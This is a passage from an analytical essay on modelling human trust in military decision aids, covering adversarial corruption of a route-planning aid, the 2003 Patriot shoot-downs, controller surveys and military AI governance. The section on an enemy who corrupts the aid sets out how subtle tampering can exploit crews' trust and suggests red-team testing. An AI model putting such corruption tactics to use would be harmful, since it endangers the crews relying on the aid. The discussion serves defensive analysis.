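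The modeller can therefore include loyalty as a penalty for rejecting a recommendation. But a questionnaire about the aid would not reveal that penalty, and few studies have measured it. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) describes an affective kind of trust, in which a person expects the other party to share the goal or support the person's general well-being. That is a reason to ask about something other than performance. An analyst would also have to ask the crew, in confidence, what happens to people who reject a recommendation.

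### An enemy who corrupts the aid

All the route aid's errors so far have been accidental, but an enemy can cause errors deliberately, in places where the aid's past reliability does not predict its performance. Researchers at the University at Buffalo, including Ann Bisantz and James Llinas, studied this problem under the name "aided adversarial decision making". Kelly and colleagues note that the group used a computerised version of the Jian checklist in its experiments on military command and control.

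The danger was plausible even then. *The Effect of External Safeguards on Human-Information System Trust* (Fields, 2001) cites a test in which the Air Force's own information warfare centre broke into 46% of the networks it tried and took total control of 28% of the systems.

Fields, an Air Force captain, ran two command-and-control experiments that varied the information participants received and how effective they believed the system's external safeguards to be. He predicted that an attack would reduce reliance on the system and that safeguards would increase it. The attack had no effect in either experiment, and the safeguards reduced reliance, possibly because describing them reminded people of the threat.

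The first result is more worrying if it means that people went on using corrupted information. Still, failing to detect an effect doesn't prove that none exists. Fields also found that people's trust in computers in specific situations helped predict their behaviour. This supports the cognitive account, but it also means an enemy might gain by leaving that trust undisturbed.

The running-count model shows why an aid's good record can help the enemy. Suppose an enemy corrupts the aid so that half of its recommendations are wrong, and the crew members stop accepting them when their trust in the aid falls below 0.75, the crew's own success rate. The table assumes that failures are evenly spaced.

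| Crew (invented figures) | Trust before the attack | Uses until it stops, if it discovers every error | Uses until it stops, if it discovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| New crew | 0.80 | 2 | 4 |
| Crew with 100 earlier successes | 0.98 | 26 | About 68 |

In the last case, the experienced crew flies about 34 wrong routes before it stops. Its long record makes it slow to notice that the aid has changed.

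One remedy is to scale down the crew's record when intelligence officers warn of tampering. Dividing both totals by ten leaves the experienced crew's trust at 0.98, but one failure then reduces it to 0.77 and a second to 0.64. Without the warning, the first failure would reduce trust only to 0.96.

A careful enemy would avoid such obvious damage. It might corrupt just five recommendations in 100, all based on maps marked as current, and choose routes that lead past its missiles. The aid would still be right 89% of the time on those maps, so the crew's best general policy would still be to accept routes based on them, even though the aid would be wrong on every route the enemy cared about.

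The modeller can add a branch for tampering to the event tree, but cannot get its probability from past frequencies. The enemy can also change that probability after studying the crew. If crews learn to trust maps with today's date, the enemy has a reason to forge today's date. An event tree takes the aid's error rates as given, so an analyst who wants to predict an enemy's response also needs a model of the enemy.

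### Few outcomes, and unclear ones

Even without tampering, operators have little to learn from in combat, where they may use an aid only a handful of times. Hidden errors can also distort what a crew infers, as the event tree showed. In a scenario written for the European Defence Agency, an outnumbered drone operator with orders to stop an armoured attack takes an AI-guided drone into the field for only the third time and then loses the signal.

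In the running-count model, two earlier successes would have raised a new crew's trust only from 0.80 to 0.83. After losing the signal, the operator may never learn whether the drone would have hit the right vehicle. If the enemy's attack then fails, she can't easily tell whether the drone, the other defenders or an enemy mistake was responsible.

Modellers can best reply by relying less on combat for evidence. Exercises and tests can provide more outcomes, and their organisers know the right answers. But tests help only if they include the situations that later arise in war, as the Patriot incidents show.

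### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles, classifies them, and can engage them automatically. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that three aircrew died. In a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the battery's radar.

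The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put Patriot's friendly-fire rate at an unacceptable 18% of engagements. This matches 11 engagements, two with friendly aircraft and nine with Iraqi missiles. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) gives three out of 12, presumably because it includes the third friendly-fire incident. Neither rate is precise, because there were so few engagements, and the 95% confidence interval for two in 11 runs from about 5% to 48%.

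Individual trust seems to have played a part. According to Razin and Alexander, the operators had time to examine the tracks, conclude that they were not missiles, and stop the engagement or destroy the interceptors in flight. They did not, because they had learned in training to trust the system even when it reported something unusual. But the British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the crew had only about a minute to decide and had followed the self-defence rules then in force.

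Not all Patriot operators trusted the system blindly. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a battery, said in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* that operators saw spurious missiles on their screens and wondered whether they were real. Some corresponded to nothing, and others were friendly aircraft. His account doesn't show what the crews that fired were thinking. But a crew following an automatic procedure can fire whether or not it believes the system.

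The official findings point to several causes besides the operator's attitude. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, which weakened some of the skills they needed to track all aircraft, friendly and hostile.

The Defense Science Board (2005), the Pentagon's science advisory panel, later published a summary of its own inquiry, which criticised the procedures as well as the training. According to MIT Technology Review, the panel found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that the US had deployed too many batteries (40, with another 22 from allies). SpaceNews reports that the panel thought troops should have had more say in choosing targets.

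The equipment also made independent checks difficult. According to SpaceNews, the systems for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly, and Patriot could not combine its radar data with that of other sensors. A suspicious operator would therefore have had little to check the classification against. A helicopter crew is in a similar position when its paper chart comes from the same old survey as the aid's map.

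| Level | What went wrong | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Individual trust | Operators did not challenge false classifications | Practice with false targets |
| Crew training | Focus on ballistic missiles; weaker awareness of other air traffic | Exercises with mixed air traffic |
| Procedures | Largely automatic operation | A larger part for operators in choosing targets |
| System design | Poor identification; no combined picture from several sensors | Better identification and shared data |

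John Hawley, a psychologist who had worked on Patriot for the Army Research Laboratory, wrote an analysis published by the Washington think tank CNAS (2017). He describes the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures. He puts much of the blame on training by routine drill, which prepared crews poorly for supervising an automatic system.

Razin and Alexander go further and argue that removing any one of the many contributing factors would have prevented the accidents. If so, misplaced trust and the procedures were both causes. To prevent another accident, it is more useful to ask which factor would be easiest to change reliably. Teaching every operator to doubt a track within a minute may be harder than changing the procedure or giving operators a second source of data.

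The institutions had also trusted Patriot too readily. Razin and Alexander write that after the 1991 Gulf War, the Army and its main contractor praised the system despite reports of close calls with friendly aircraft and an unpublished warning of future trouble. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the Defense Science Board, which called the problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that it had never received a robust fix.

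Tests before the 2003 war could not have justified much confidence that aircraft would be classified correctly. They included a few intercepts, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights, whereas friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties during the war. If, for illustration, 300 simulated aircraft had passed without a false classification, the true error rate could still have been as high as 1% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), or 300 false classifications over 30,000 sorties. This calculation assumes that the simulated flights resembled the real ones, but Razin and Alexander say that many wartime flights had features the tests lacked.

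A cognitive model is still useful here because it shows how success in one condition can mislead operators in another. Patriot hit all nine ballistic missiles it engaged, by Razin and Alexander's count, but the target was friendly in both of its engagements with aircraft. An operator who kept one count across all engagements would have had good reason to trust the system until the first shoot-down. The model can't explain why the Army left that operator so dependent on a single classification.

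### Students, simulators and the word "trust"

Robert Hoffman and his colleagues have warned against generalising about trust from student samples and small simulated tasks. Much of the evidence behind the models comes from such samples and tasks, including the Berlin studies of practice failures and the Yang memory task. Studies closer to military work are fewer, and most are smaller.

In laboratory studies, researchers know whether each recommendation was right, so these studies are good evidence that certain effects exist, such as trust changing more after a visible failure than after a success. They are much weaker evidence for the size of those effects among people whose lives depend on an aid. A modeller should therefore keep the form of the rule for updating trust separate from its parameter values, and estimate those values again for military crews.

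Experienced operators may not think in the terms researchers use. Kelly and colleagues looked at evaluations of a conflict-alert system that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft may come too close. The system entered service in Britain in March 1996, after long trials, and its evaluators regularly surveyed controllers. None of the reports Kelly and colleagues cite used the word "trust". The reports covered nuisance alerts, training, display improvements and how well the system worked as a safety net.

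Controllers' statements about trust can also differ from how they treat a working system. In interviews with four controllers about possible future tools, a typical comment was that a tool would never be trustworthy again after a failure. Yet controllers had come to accept and rely on conflict alerts despite known reliability problems. Kelly and colleagues conclude that controllers will trust automation if they understand its limits and can clearly see its benefits. It may also matter that the tools in the interviews were imaginary, whereas controllers knew from experience what conflict alerts were good for.

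Managers can also misjudge operators. In a Dutch survey, managers tended to expect air traffic controllers to distrust new technology and struggle to learn it. But over 60% of the controllers disagreed with a statement that they didn't trust new air traffic technology. An analyst who takes a model's starting values from a squadron's commanders instead of its crews could make the same mistake.

This doesn't show that controllers lack the attitude researchers call trust, since they may use another word for it. But it is a good reason to ask operators concrete questions, such as how often an alert is wrong at a busy crossing point and what they would do about it.

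### Recent evidence on military AI

There is more recent evidence on how defence ministries intend to govern AI decision support than on how officers use it. The West Point experiment of May 2025 comes close to testing how officers use it, but the cadets had no commander to satisfy and no enemy interfering with the advice.

British rules are based on the assumption that training and explanation will produce appropriate reliance. *Principles into Practice* reports that Joint Service Publication 936, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024, requires people who work with AI to have suitable qualifications and experience, and that it emphasises systems that operators can understand and predict.

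Offering explanations is sensible, but they don't always improve the calibration of users' trust. Razin and Alexander cite research in which users quickly formed a general judgement of whether to trust the AI instead of examining each explanation critically. Unless users have a strong reason to study an explanation, its presence alone may reassure them. Explanations can also add to workload. A ministry that only counts how many of its systems offer explanations will not find out whether its officers reject more wrong recommendations.

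The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) assesses how mature the department is in putting responsible AI into practice. The objections about orders and organisational trust suggest that the institution matters, so this evidence is valuable, but it does not measure how much operators rely on decision aids. An intelligence officer in an organisation with excellent policies could still accept a wrong target identification.

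GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026) describes a study that NATO's science organisation released on 14 January. The study concerns meaningful human control and how to balance human decisions with increasingly autonomous systems. This raises a practical difficulty for a trust model, because even when a rule gives an officer the final decision, the officer's approval adds little without the time, information and permission to refuse.

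More useful evidence would come from logs of real officers using AI decision support in exercises where the correct answers are known and the orders in force are recorded. Analysts could then see which recommendations officers accepted, what they checked and what they had the authority to reject. If armed forces keep these logs secret, as they may have good reason to, outside analysts will have to treat forecasts of officers' reliance as untested.

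### Questions for judging a model

An analyst should start by finding out who the researchers tested. A rule fitted to students may be a reasonable first guess for new crews, but it needs testing on crews who already know the aid, its reputation and the work. Averages can also hide differences between ranks. A junior officer and a squadron commander may expect the same reliability from the route aid but differ greatly in how easily they can reject its advice.

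What operators can refuse also matters. An experiment in which participants freely choose between their own answer and the aid's can measure preferences that an order would override. The analyst should list the responses open to the crew on each kind of flight, including how long each takes, what permission it requires and how it could affect the crew's standing. If the crew can only accept the aid's answer, predicting its trust more accurately will not help predict its reliance on the aid.

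A cognitive model can also leave out who answers for the result. When the map is old, the crew's own routes are wrong less often than the aid's (25% against 40%), so the crew should plan its own. But suppose the squadron blames a crew twice as much for flying a wrong route of its own as for following the aid into danger. A crew that wants to minimise blame will then accept the aid's route. It will do so whenever a wrong route of its own brings more than 1.6 times the blame of a wrong route from the aid, and training about old maps will not change that.

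Finally, the analyst should ask what an enemy would change if it knew how crews decide. The squadron can test this in a simulator by giving the crew's policy to a red team, a group that plays the enemy, and letting it alter a few recommendations. For crews that rely on the map's date, the red team would probably start by forging it. If the crews then accept the altered routes, they need a check that does not depend on the date, such as a recent photograph from a separate source.
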